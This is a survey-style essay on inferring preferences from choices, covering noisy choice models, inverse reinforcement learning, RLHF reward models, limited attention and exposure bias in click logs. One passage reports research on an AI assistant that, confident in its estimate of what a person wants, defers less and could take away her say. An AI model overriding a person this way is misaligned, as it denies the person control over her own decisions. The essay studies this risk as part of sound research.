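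Suppose the errors in the shopper's recorded quantities are independent and normally distributed. If their standard deviation is half a unit, errors alone would reach 2 about one time in five, and his purchases would be compatible with a stable utility. If it is 0.2 units, errors alone would reach 2 less than once in 600 times, and the analyst would reject a stable utility. The procedure wrongly rejects a true maximizer at most 5 percent of the time. It does not limit how often the analyst fails to reject a non-maximizer, but Krishnamurthy also shows how to choose the maneuvers to make this less frequent.

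The noise in this test comes from the analyst's instruments, whereas in a random utility model it affects the choice itself. If the shopper picks up the wrong tea by accident, even a perfect record of his purchases will show the wrong tea. The test therefore suits a radar better than a person, although Krishnamurthy shows how a radar's designers could hide its utility by making its responses slightly suboptimal.

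### Separating goals from errors

All the methods for noisy choices so far assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot confirm this from behavior alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her goals, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into actions and includes all her skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R).

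Suppose the viewer always plays the cooking lesson instead of the football match. Her behavior fits at least three explanations:

- She prefers cooking and always picks the better option.
- She prefers football and always picks the worse option.
- She has no preference and plays cooking lessons out of habit.

The first two explanations are an example of a general symmetry. For any planner p, we can define a planner −p that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p combined with −R produces the same actions as p combined with R in every situation, so more data would not help us distinguish the two pairs. The logit model has the same symmetry, since v(a)/s doesn't change if we reverse the signs of both v and s. Analysts avoid the problem by requiring s to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

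The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, so simplicity does not favor the true goals over their opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and reversing the signs of the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program. They also show that some of the simplest explanations are degenerate. For example, we could give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and assume that she always takes the most rewarding action. This explanation implies that she never makes a mistake and that she wanted everything she did, including missing her train.

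A realistic explanation would be longer, because it would have to describe her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann note, for example, that the arbitrary numbers in the experiment by Ariely and coauthors seem to have a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the realistic explanation is longer, but they state this as a conjecture and don't prove it. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the true explanation the shortest, but reversing two signs takes little code in any ordinary language.

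In practice, nobody thinks the viewer hates cooking. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what behavior is sensible, which don't come from observing behavior. They call these normative assumptions and hope that the rest can be inferred from a few of them and enough data.

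### How much assumptions about error can help

Even a weak assumption can be enough to show which option a person prefers. Suppose everyone would rather gain 10 euros than lose 10 euros, and the viewer nearly always takes the gain. This rules out the possibility that she always picks the worse option, at least when money is involved. If we also assume that she chooses videos in the same way, we can conclude that she prefers cooking. Nishimura and colleagues made a similar assumption about hotel prices to rule out complete indifference.

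This doesn't help with errors that affect only some choices. Suppose she wants to go to bed at eleven but plays another episode every night. The logit model treats errors as random, so an error she makes every night looks like a strong preference for staying up. An analyst who knew about her weakness could correct for it. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Chan and coauthors in which knowing a person's type of irrationality made it possible to infer the reward more accurately than from an optimal expert. It also cites a 2019 study by Shah and coauthors, which concluded that it is difficult to learn people's biases from their behavior without prior knowledge.

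No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model affects the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove an encouraging result and a discouraging one, which applies when actions vary continuously, as in steering a vehicle. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a hypothetical person whose behavior is as close to the model as we like but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by making her deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

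The encouraging result requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never cause her to switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most (2/c) × D, where D measures how far the person's true choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, and c measures how sharply the choices distinguish between different rewards. The bound therefore shrinks in proportion to the error in the model.

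Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident, and then on ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The researchers tried to infer the pad's position, which served as the reward. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an analyst who assumed expert piloting could misjudge where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and gradually mixed its behavior into their model of an expert. As the model became more like the players, the estimate of the pad's position improved, with no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the inferred reward.

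This is good evidence that the worst case need not occur, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. Hong and colleagues calculate D at the person's true reward, which they knew because they had set the goal of the game. In ordinary life the analyst doesn't know the true reward. If the viewer prefers football but tends to pick the worse option, a logit model with the wrong sign fits her choices perfectly. D is then large, but nothing in the data shows it. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data point to a single true reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann dispute.

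Other theoretical work is less encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed how far a person's behavior can depart from optimal or Boltzmann-rational behavior before an analyst draws wrong conclusions about the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they derived exact conditions for the error in the inferred reward to stay below a given threshold, and concluded that very mild mistakes in the model of behavior can lead to very large errors in the reward.

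The two groups probably disagree mainly because they want different things. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee, which a single harmful departure can break. Hong and colleagues bound the average error for people who satisfy log-concavity, and give a simple navigation problem in which that assumption fails. They warn that anyone who relied on the bound in such a case could unknowingly make a disastrous inference. Analysts with data on real people can rarely check the assumption, so the bound is more a reason to improve models of human error than to trust any particular estimate.

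These theorems do not depend on how capable AI systems are, so recent progress has not made them obsolete. The standard model of how people choose has also changed little. In 2017 Armstrong and Mindermann described noisy rationality as the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, and according to Krishnamurthy, developers still use the Bradley-Terry version of it to train large language models.

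### Forced comparisons

A rater who has to pick one of two answers can't say that she is unable to compare them. Suppose a user asks how to tell his children about his illness. One answer is kinder and the other more complete, and the rater has no view on how much completeness is worth a loss of kindness. If she sees the pair several times, she may pick each answer about half the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a system that assumes she can compare any two options.

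The Bradley-Terry model would treat her as indifferent between the answers, even if she finds them incomparable. A small improvement to one answer can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose we correct a spelling mistake in the kinder answer, and she chooses the corrected version over the original 95 percent of the time. If she had been indifferent between the two answers, she should now prefer the kinder one. If she finds them incomparable, she may still choose each about half the time.

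No set of rewards can reproduce this pattern. The even splits imply that both versions of the kind answer have the same reward as the complete answer, and therefore as each other, but she chooses the corrected version over the original 95 percent of the time, which implies a gap of 2.94 between them. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit predicts that she will choose the corrected version over the original 79 percent of the time, and over the complete answer 66 percent of the time. The model therefore understates her one firm preference and predicts another that she doesn't have.

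This could affect how an AI system treats her. Benavoli and colleagues study an AI assistant that can act on its own estimate of what a person wants or leave the decision to her. The assistant has less reason to defer to her if it is confident in its estimate and takes her to be irrational. A person who simply found two options incomparable might then lose her say over which to take. Benavoli and colleagues recommend models that represent uncertainty about people's utilities and allow incomplete preferences.

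A simpler remedy is to let raters answer "I can't compare these". Developers would lose some data, and tired raters might choose that option to avoid thinking. Raters could also explain what each answer lacks, but the Bradley-Terry formula would not use the explanation.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the broader criticism that RLHF relies on revealed preference theory because it infers people's values from their choices. They say the same of direct preference optimization, a newer method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences instead. They argue that this risks reducing complex, culturally dependent values to choices between two options, and that current methods treat preferences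 as if they were fixed and the same for everyone.

Their sample probably exaggerates how common this is, because they selected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four influential works, including well-known papers on RLHF. But the logic of their criticism doesn't depend on the count, because a reward model that gives every answer a single number assumes that raters' preferences are complete, independent of the menu and, apart from noise, transitive.

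Revealed preference theory also provides tests of such assumptions, but the standard training procedure doesn't include them. Before fitting a reward, a developer could show raters the same pair of answers twice and look for reversals, or show them three answers in all three pairings and look for cycles. Rawat's survey has a section on revealed preference tests in its chapter on RLHF. Such tests would detect the rater who could not compare the two answers about illness, but not the one who consistently follows guidelines he disagrees with.

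Smart and colleagues also report that researchers increasingly replace human raters with language models. A language model can compare thousands of pairs of answers cheaply and may be very consistent. But a utility fitted to its judgments describes the language model, so developers need separate evidence that any person would have chosen the same answers.

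## When people do not compare all the options

The models of noisy choice allow for mistakes, but they still assume that a person evaluates every option on the menu. Suppose a traveler opens a booking site with 200 hotels, looks at six and books one. The six hotels are his consideration set, the part of the menu that he evaluates before choosing. His booking shows that he likes the hotel at least as much as the other five he looked at, but not how he ranks it against the 194 he skipped. The site's log may not record which hotels he skipped.

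### Stopping early, shortlisting and giving up

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often examine options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, a rule known as satisficing. Suppose any hotel rated above 8 satisfies the traveler. He reads down the list and books the first such hotel, or the highest-rated one if none is above 8.

If the site always lists the hotels in the same order, his bookings satisfy SARP. The ranking that explains them puts the satisfactory hotels first, in list order, and the others below, in order of rating. If the site shuffles the list each time, he may book any of the satisfactory hotels, and his bookings will often contradict each other. Caplin, Dean and Martin point out in *Search and Satisficing* (2011) that choices alone can test the satisficing model only if the order of search never changes.

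People also make shortlists. In a model that Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed in 2007, a person eliminates every option that another option beats on one criterion, then uses a different criterion to choose among the rest. Unlike the satisficer, she looks at every option at least briefly.

When there are many options, some people keep what they have instead of comparing them all. In Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance program for elderly people, over 90 percent of returning customers choose the same plan as the year before. Some like their plan, but others may never have looked at the alternatives.

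An analyst who assumes nothing about which options a person considers can infer nothing about her preferences from her choices, since she may have chosen an option only because she ignored all the others. The analyst therefore has to assume something about how the options she considers change from one menu to another.

### The attention filter

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that removing an option a person did not consider leaves her consideration set unchanged. If Γ(S) is the set of options she considers on menu S, then Γ(S) = Γ(S \ x) whenever x is not in Γ(S), where S \ x is the menu without x. They call Γ an attention filter if it has this property.

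Someone who reads only the first page of search results has an attention filter, because removing a result from the second page doesn't change the first. So does someone who compares only the three cheapest suppliers. A person who studies every option on menus of three but only two options on menus of four does not have one, because removing an option she ignored from the longer menu would make her look at the other option she had ignored.

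Suppose a woman chooses A from {A, B, C} and B from {A, B}. On the standard reading, these choices contradict each other, but they could also be explained by an attention filter. If she has such a filter and had ignored C when choosing from {A, B, C}, removing C would not have changed her consideration set, and she would have chosen A again. She must therefore have considered C, and since she chose A, she prefers A to C.

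Her choices do not show whether she prefers A or B. She may prefer A but have overlooked it on the menu of two, or she may prefer B but have overlooked it on the menu of three. Of the six possible rankings, the three that put A above C all fit her choices.

In general, if someone chooses x from a menu and removing y changes her choice, she prefers x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that her choices from every possible menu reveal only these preferences and those that follow by transitivity.

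The rule can identify a favorite that loses every pairwise choice. Suppose a man chooses C from {A, B, C}, A from {A, B}, A from {A, C} and B from {B, C}. Removing A from the full menu changes his choice from C to B, and removing B changes it from C to A, so he prefers C to both. He must have overlooked C when it was paired with A or B alone. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest that C may be hard to find, and that he searches for it only when he faces a difficult choice between A and B.

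This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute. Utility maximization without ties permits only 6 of the 24 possible records of choices among three videos, but the theory of attention filters permits all 24. This is because choices among three options can reveal only that the one chosen from the full menu is preferred to one or both of the others, and these preferences cannot contradict each other.

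With four options, a viewer's choices can imply contradictory preferences. If she chooses A from {A, B, C} and C from {A, C}, she prefers A to B. If she also chooses B from {A, B, D} and D from {B, D}, she prefers B to A, so no attention filter can explain all four choices.

Under this assumption, perfectly consistent choices reveal no preferences, because the person may have considered only the chosen option each time, like the viewer who always plays the first title on an alphabetical list. An analyst who assumed that this viewer considers at least two options on every menu could infer a full ranking from his choices between pairs, but the assumption would be false because he considers only one.

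### When the wrong assumption reverses the ranking

Some economists prefer to judge welfare without a theory of how people choose. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that one option is better for a person than another if she sometimes chooses it when the other is available and never makes the opposite choice. Masatlioglu and colleagues show how this rule can rank options incorrectly.

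In one example, a supermarket sells four products, and a customer ranks them A, B, C, D from best to worst. She visits only the first aisle, which has room for two products. The staff put C and D there whenever they are in stock. B gets a place only if D is sold out, and A only if there is still room.

| Products in stock | Products in the first aisle | She buys |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | C, D | C |
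| A, B, C | B, C | B |
| A, B | A, B | A |
| B, D | D | D |

She never buys B when D is in stock, and she sometimes buys D when B is in stock, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion puts D above B. Under the attention filter, the first two rows show that she prefers C to D, and the second and third show that she prefers B to C, which together correctly imply that she prefers B to D.

The attention filter can mislead an analyst too. Suppose a woman is choosing among three flats in different neighborhoods along a tram line. The northern flat costs 900 a month, the central one 850 and the southern one 800. She likes the north best and the south least. She rules out a flat if the next neighborhood along the line has a cheaper one, then takes her favorite of the rest.

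With all three flats available, the central flat rules out the northern one, and the southern flat rules out the central one, so she takes the southern flat. If someone else rents the central flat, nothing rules out the northern one, and she takes it. An analyst who assumed an attention filter would conclude from this change that she prefers the southern flat to the central one, when she actually prefers the central one. The assumption fails because removing the central flat changed her shortlist even though that flat was not on it.

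### Gaps in the record

The rule for attention filters compares menus that differ by a single option. Few analysts observe enough menus to use it often, since ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more options, and fifteen form 32,752. *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) works out what analysts can infer when they observe choices from only some of the menus.

Suppose someone chooses A from {A, B, C, D} and B from {A, B}. She must have considered C or D on the larger menu, because otherwise removing both would have changed nothing. She therefore prefers A to at least one of them, but her choices don't show which.

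Menus that only partly overlap reveal even less. If she chooses A from {A, B, C} and B from {A, B, D}, we can infer only that she prefers A to C or B to D. If she had ignored both C and D, she would have considered the same options on each menu as on {A, B}, and so made the same choice both times. She must therefore have considered C or D, and preferred her choice to it.

To test the theory, the analyst looks for a ranking that satisfies all such statements. If every statement has the form "A beats at least one of these options", a computer can build the ranking from the bottom. It finds an option that doesn't have to beat any unplaced option, places it next, and repeats. This is about as simple as checking SARP. Statements such as "A beats C or B beats D" are harder to handle, and de Clippel and Rozen prove that checking more general kinds of restrictions is computationally hard.

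They also found a mistake in earlier tests, which checked only whether the theory fit the menus in the data. Consider these six choices.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| {A, D} | D |
| {D, E} | E |
| {A, B, C} | C |
| {A, C, D} | A |
| {B, C, D} | B |
| {B, D, E} | D |

A ranking and a set of consideration sets can explain all six observed choices, but those choices imply two different choices from {B, C}, a menu that nobody observed. Removing C from {A, C, D} changes the choice from A to D, so she prefers A to C. She chose C from {A, B, C}, so she must have ignored A there, and removing A would leave her choosing C from {B, C}. Similarly, removing B from {B, D, E} changes the choice from D to E, so she prefers D to B. She chose B from {B, C, D}, so she must have ignored D there, and removing D would leave her choosing B from {B, C}. She can't choose both, so no attention filter that covers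 every menu fits her choices. An analyst who missed this would accept the theory and then find that it made no prediction for {B, C}.

### Attention that varies at random

A person may notice an option on one visit and miss it on the next. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017) allow for this in *A Random Attention Model* by assuming monotonic attention, which means that removing an option never makes a person less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining options.

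Suppose a shopper chooses A from {A, B, C} on 60 percent of her visits, but from {A, C} on only 50 percent. If she preferred B to A, she would choose A from the larger menu only when she overlooked B. Removing B then could not lower A's share, because every consideration set without B would be at least as likely as before. A's share fell, so she prefers A to B.

In a standard random utility model, removing one option can never make another less likely to be chosen, so her choices would refute that model. Under monotonic attention, the same choices reveal her preference. Often, though, several rankings fit the same choice probabilities, and the analyst learns only the comparisons that all of those rankings share.

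Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, extend the approach to populations in which tastes differ. They keep the assumption of monotonic attention and add the assumption that the distribution of preferences is stable. Their method requires data on choices from only some of the possible menus, and a statistical test can reject the two assumptions jointly.

Cheung (2022), in *Essays on Consumer Choice and Social Preference*, studies a different assumption, that each product gets less attention as the menu grows. An analyst can then put bounds on attention. If a shopper picks a certain jam on 30 percent of her visits to a shelf of 24 jams, she must consider it on at least 30 percent of her visits to a shelf of six that includes it, even if she picks it from the smaller shelf only 10 percent of the time.

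In a chapter with Masatlioglu, Cheung also asks whether recommendations change what people notice or what they like. Suppose a shopper buys A when the site recommends nothing, B when it recommends only B, and A when it recommends both. If recommendations only made her aware of products, buying B would show that she prefers it to A, which she already knew about, and she would still buy B when the site recommended both. Her choices make sense if a recommendation makes a product more attractive to her, since A regains its lead when the site recommends both.

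### Separating attention from preference with prices

An analyst who can't vary the menu may still be able to use price changes to separate attention from preference, as Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) do in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* Suppose a customer has one insurance plan and could switch to another. If she compares both plans every year, a $100 increase in the price of her own plan should make her as likely to switch as a $100 cut in the price of the other. But if she looks at the alternatives only when her own plan gets worse, she may respond to the increase and never notice the cut.

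The size of this asymmetry shows how much the price affects attention. Let p₀ be the price of the current plan and μ the probability that the customer wakes up and compares the plans, which depends only on p₀. The probability that she chooses the rival plan is s = μs*, where s* is the probability that she chooses it if she is awake. Let s₀ be the probability that she keeps her current plan and p₁ the price of the rival. With full attention the two cross-price effects are equal, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other, leaving

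∂log μ/∂p₀ = (∂s/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p₁)/s

For example, suppose the rival has 10 percent of customers. Raising the current plan's price by $1 increases that share by 0.3 percentage points, while cutting the rival's price by $1 increases it by only 0.2. The difference of 0.1 points is 1 percent of the rival's share, so the price increase made customers about 1 percent more likely to consider other plans.

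This gives the change in attention but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone would compare all the plans if their current one became expensive enough, then use the changes to calculate attention at lower prices. In practice they also assume a logit formula for attention, which requires much less variation in prices. A second version of the model gives each product its own probability of being noticed, and a third combines the first two.

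All three versions assume that, apart from attention, people respond symmetrically to price differences. If customers resent an increase in their own plan's price more than they welcome an equal discount elsewhere, the method will count their resentment as inattention. As *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes, the method also assumes that unobserved differences in taste are independent of unobserved differences in consideration. That assumption would fail if the people who care most about saving money also look at the most plans.

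Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices from random selections of ten products from the university bookstore. The computer varied the prices and showed expensive products more often. They then tried to infer the students' tastes and the probability that each product had appeared, using only the prices and the final choices.

A logit model that assumed all ten products were always available gave a price coefficient of −0.054, compared with −0.173 when the researchers used the true menus. The ordinary model made students seem hardly to mind high prices, because they often bought the expensive products that the computer kept showing them. The new method gave −0.196 or −0.157, depending on how the researchers fitted it, and estimated fairly accurately how price affected a product's chance of appearing. This shows that the method works when attention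 follows the assumed rule, but not that people's attention does follow it, because the computer decided what the students saw.

The researchers then studied 79,286 people with Medicare drug plans in 2008 and 2009. On average they had about 12 plans to choose from, and 94 percent kept the plan they had. Their decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to the premium of their own plan as to the premiums of rival plans. A model in which everyone considered every plan could account for so little switching only if getting used to a new plan cost the equivalent of $1,224. A model that allowed people to consider only some plans reduced the estimate to $287. In this second model, only 15 percent of people looked beyond their current plan, and the average person considered 1.97 plans.

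In a 2017 working paper with the same title, Abaluck and Adams also applied the method to hotel choices on Expedia.com, where the lists of options are much longer.

### Recording the search

A more direct approach is to observe what people do before they decide. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) develops a theory of provisional choices, where a provisional choice is the option a person would take if she had to stop at a given moment. If she drops one provisional choice for another, she has presumably seen both, so the switch reveals that she prefers the new one, even if she has ignored the rest of the menu.

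With Martin, they tested the theory on students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money, written in words as a series of additions and subtractions. Everyone prefers more money, so the researchers knew which option was best. In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit, and each received the value of two of their choices. Students could select an option provisionally before submitting their final choice, and the researchers used these selections to estimate the value at which the students stopped searching.

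| Options | Operations in each | Choices that missed the best option | Estimated stopping value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $10.05 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $8.41 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $11.73 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $8.39 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $16.38 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $10.39 |

Overall, the students missed the best option 38 percent of the time and lost an average of $3.12 per round. An analyst who assumed they had compared every option would often conclude that they preferred less money to more.

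In the second experiment, 76 students faced the same kinds of menus, but the computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. This gave them a reason to always keep the best option they had found so far selected. Students switched to an option worth less than their previous one in only about 10 percent of rounds. For 68 of the 76 students, the sequence of selections fit item-by-item search better than almost all random sequences did.

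Satisficing also described fairly well when the students stopped searching. A single stopping value for each type of menu accounted for about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue when the options were simple, and 78 percent when they were complex. About half the students searched from the top of the screen down, and these students did worse when the best option was near the bottom.

Caplin and colleagues considered whether the students had examined every option but added badly. A model of calculation errors needed very large errors to fit the choices, and it still predicted better results on long, complex menus than the students achieved. It also couldn't explain why the students so rarely switched to a lower amount.

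*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) supports the same division between searching and choosing. In this eye-tracking study, people under time pressure chose well among the items they had looked at, but they looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices.

Online shops already record some of this information. In the lecture slides *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) derives two predictions for such records. A satisficer should choose the last option she looked at, unless she has looked at them all, and she should be more likely to stop looking the more valuable the best option she has seen is.

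In *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022) propose a recommender that estimates a shopper's tastes only from the products she probably knows about. They suggest inferring which products she knows from her browsing history, her earlier purchases and the most popular items. They tested the recommender on simulated shoppers because real data don't include what people would be willing to pay. Browsing records are an imperfect measure of which products a shopper considers, since she can reject a product from its picture without opening its page, or open the page and hardly read it.

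When options are hard to evaluate, people might consider fewer of them, or their preferences might change. In *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018), Aguiar, Boccardi, Kashaev and Kim examined this with an experiment that collected choices from every possible subset of the products and varied how hard they were to evaluate. Consideration changed with difficulty, but they could not reject the hypothesis that preferences stayed the same. That failure to reject would be weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing here because the same data were informative enough to detect the change in consideration. If the result is right, an analyst who fits a standard random utility model to difficult choices will mistake the effect of difficulty for a difference in taste.

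### Whether it is rational to ignore options

If each hotel page takes two minutes to read, the traveler would need almost seven hours to read all 200. Economists often argue that he is right to stop early, because the expected improvement isn't worth the time. On this view, he is still maximizing utility once we account for the time comparing takes.

Such a person would usually have an attention filter. Suppose he considered only A and B on a menu of A, B, C and D. If D sold out, he would have no reason to start considering C, since he could have done so before. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that this holds whatever his costs and beliefs are, unless he learns something from the menu. For example, he might infer from a sold-out hotel that there is a festival in town, which could change which hotels are worth checking.

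Caplin and colleagues showed that the best rule in their first experiment is to stop when the expected gain from examining another option is no longer worth the effort. The amounts in the experiment followed roughly an exponential distribution with a mean of $4, so for someone who cares only about the average payment, the expected gain at a current best of u dollars is 4 × exp(−u/4). If she values the effort of examining an option at 40 cents, she should stop once she finds one worth about $9.20 or more. The length of the menu doesn't affect this value, because the expected gain from the next option is the same whether five or thirty-five remain.

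The students followed this theory only in part. They accepted less when the options were complex, as the theory predicts if complex options take more effort to examine. But their stopping value for simple options rose from $10.05 on menus of ten to $16.38 on menus of forty. The formula implies that examining an option took effort worth 32 cents on the short menus and less than 7 cents on the long ones, though the sums were equally hard. In the second experiment, further search became less likely to affect the payment as time passed, so the stopping value should have fallen during each round, but the researchers found no evidence that it did. They suggest that the students used a rule of thumb that works reasonably well in many settings, an explanation close to Simon's original idea.

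A defender could reply that the burden of comparing options varies in ways the researchers didn't measure. But this explanation fits almost any behavior if the analyst can assume a different burden for every menu. Testing it requires separate evidence of the burden, such as the time people spend on each option or what they would pay someone else to do the comparison.

A successful defense would show that the traveler had a good reason to stop looking after six hotels, and that contradictions between his bookings need not mean his tastes are unstable. Even so, it would not justify inferring that he prefers his hotel to all the others on the site, because he might gladly swap his room for one in the seventh hotel if a friend told him about it.

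Such help could benefit people whether or not they were right to stop comparing plans. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl don't estimate how much effort it takes to compare Medicare plans, so their results don't show whether the 85 percent who looked no further were being rational. They could still simulate a policy that automatically moves people to cheaper plans and lets them opt out. In the simulation, moving everyone produced almost no benefit on average, because for many people the savings didn't make up for the trouble of getting used to a new plan, but moving only those who would save at least $300 produced large benefits.

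## When offered options are not perceived

A website's log records the menu from the seller's side. It lists the options that the site sent to a person's screen, but not how they looked to the person or why the site sent them. An analyst who takes these menus at face value can go wrong in three ways:

- The log lists an option that never came into the person's view, perhaps because it was too far down the page.
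- The person saw the option but misjudged its price or quality.
- The site selected the menu to suit the person, so people with different menus also have different tastes.

Exposure is whether an option came into a person's view. It comes before consideration, so a traveler can't evaluate a hotel that never appeared on his screen, though he can still ignore one he has seen.

### Clicks on options that people may not have seen

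Some methods of learning preferences from clicks ignore whether the user saw the alternatives. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) assumes that a user prefers every item he has viewed to every item he has not. If he has watched 10 of a service's 5,000 films, this produces 49,900 comparisons, many of them with films that probably never appeared on his screen. The method then fits a score for each film with the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model. Rendle and colleagues acknowledge that the unwatched films include both films he doesn't want and films he might watch later. They designed the method to produce good recommendations, and it did better than its rivals in their tests. But a comparison is weak evidence of what he prefers unless he knew about both films.

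The examination model corrects for exposure by splitting the probability of a click into two factors:

probability of a click = probability that the person sees the option × probability of a click once seen

According to *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010), Richardson and coauthors proposed this model for advertisements, and others then applied it to search results. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) assumes that the first factor depends only on the option's position on the page, and the second only on its relevance to the person.

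Suppose a site displays two products, X near the top of the page and Y near the bottom.

| Product | Displays that lead to a click | Displays in which people see it | Clicks once seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12% | 80% | 0.12 / 0.8 = 15% |
| Y | 5% | 20% | 0.05 / 0.2 = 25% |

The raw click rates make X look more than twice as popular as Y. The corrected rates reverse the ranking.

The reversal depends on how often people see each option. If they see X 80 percent of the time, Y has the higher corrected rate only if they see Y in less than a third of displays. If they saw Y in 40 percent of displays, its corrected rate would be 12.5 percent, still below X's.

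The corrected rates also describe the audience as a whole rather than any one person in it. A quarter of the people who see Y click on it, but they may be different people from those who click on X, and perhaps no one in the audience has compared X with Y.

### Weighting clicks by exposure

Joachims and colleagues apply the correction to each click separately. If people see an option with probability p, a click on it counts as 1/p clicks. In 1,000 displays, X gets 120 clicks, each counted as 1.25, for a total of 150. Y gets 50 clicks, each counted as 5, for a total of 250. We would expect these totals if people had seen both products every time.

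To see why this works, suppose a share r of people want an option and click on it whenever they see it. The expected number of clicks per display is p × r, and multiplying by 1/p gives r. The analyst never has to interpret a missing click, which could mean either that the person didn't see the option or didn't want it.

The method requires every option that somebody wants to have some chance of being seen, because weighting cannot correct for clicks that could never happen. The probability of exposure must also depend only on things the analyst observes. Suppose eager buyers scroll further down the page, and the log doesn't record who is eager. Clicks at the bottom then come from unusually eager people, so the weights will exaggerate how much everyone else wants those products.

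Large weights also make the results noisy. With 1,000 displays of each product, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 1.3 percentage points for X and 3.4 for Y. If people saw Y only 1 percent of the time, each click would count as 100, and a few accidental clicks could rank Y above everything else on the site. In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found their method robust to noisy clicks and to errors in the exposure probabilities. The method also improved the results of a working search engine.

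### Telling "not seen" from "not wanted"

The analyst still has to find out how often people see each position. If Y always appears in tenth place and 5 percent of people click it, it could be that 20 percent see it and a quarter of those click. It could also be that 50 percent see it and a tenth of those click, or that everyone sees it and 5 percent click. With more data from the same page, the analyst could estimate the 5 percent more precisely but still couldn't tell which of these is true.

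Ordinary logs often have this problem because sites put the options they expect people to want at the top. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examines models that use two neural networks. One predicts an item's relevance from its content, and the other uses its position and other information to predict whether people see it. These models rank items less well when the data come from a site that doesn't order its results at random. To estimate the effect of position, an analyst typically needs to observe the same result for the same search in two positions.

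A site can create such observations by swapping results at random, as *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes. For some searches, the site swaps the first result with, say, the tenth. Suppose the original top results get clicks 16 percent of the time when they stay in first place and 4 percent when the site moves them to tenth. Because the site chose at random which ones to move, the two groups were equally relevant on average, so people must be a quarter as likely to see tenth place as first.

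The swap gives only the ratio between the two exposures, but that is enough to rank products. If X was in first place and Y in tenth, dividing Y's click rate by the exposure ratio of a quarter gives 20 percent, compared with 12 percent for X. The ratio of 20 to 12 is the same as 25 to 15.

Random swaps make the site slightly worse for the people who get them, so Joachims and colleagues use them only in a small pilot experiment. An analyst who can't experiment has to rely on a model of exposure, perhaps one based on eye-tracking studies of other people. The usual assumption that exposure depends only on position may be wrong. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* allows the effect of position to vary with the search. Someone who searches for a bank by name may look only at the first result, while someone comparing laptops may read the whole page. In the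 cascade model, people read from the top and stop when they find something they want. Replacing X with a better product would then reduce Y's exposure, even though Y hadn't moved.

### An experiment with random rankings

In an experiment, the travel site Expedia showed some people searching for hotels its usual ranking and showed others the hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analyzed 166,036 of these searches from an eight-month period.

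When Expedia listed hotels in random order, a hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether they booked it after clicking. Under Expedia's usual ranking, position seemed to affect both decisions, because Expedia puts the hotels that people are likely to book near the top. An analyst with only data from the usual ranking would therefore mistake some of a hotel's appeal for an effect of its position.

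The results support the idea that a hotel's position affects whether people look at it but not how much they like it. The evidence on booking is not quite conclusive, because people who scroll a long way down and click on a hotel may be unusually determined to book one. This could hide a small effect of position on how attractive the hotel seems.

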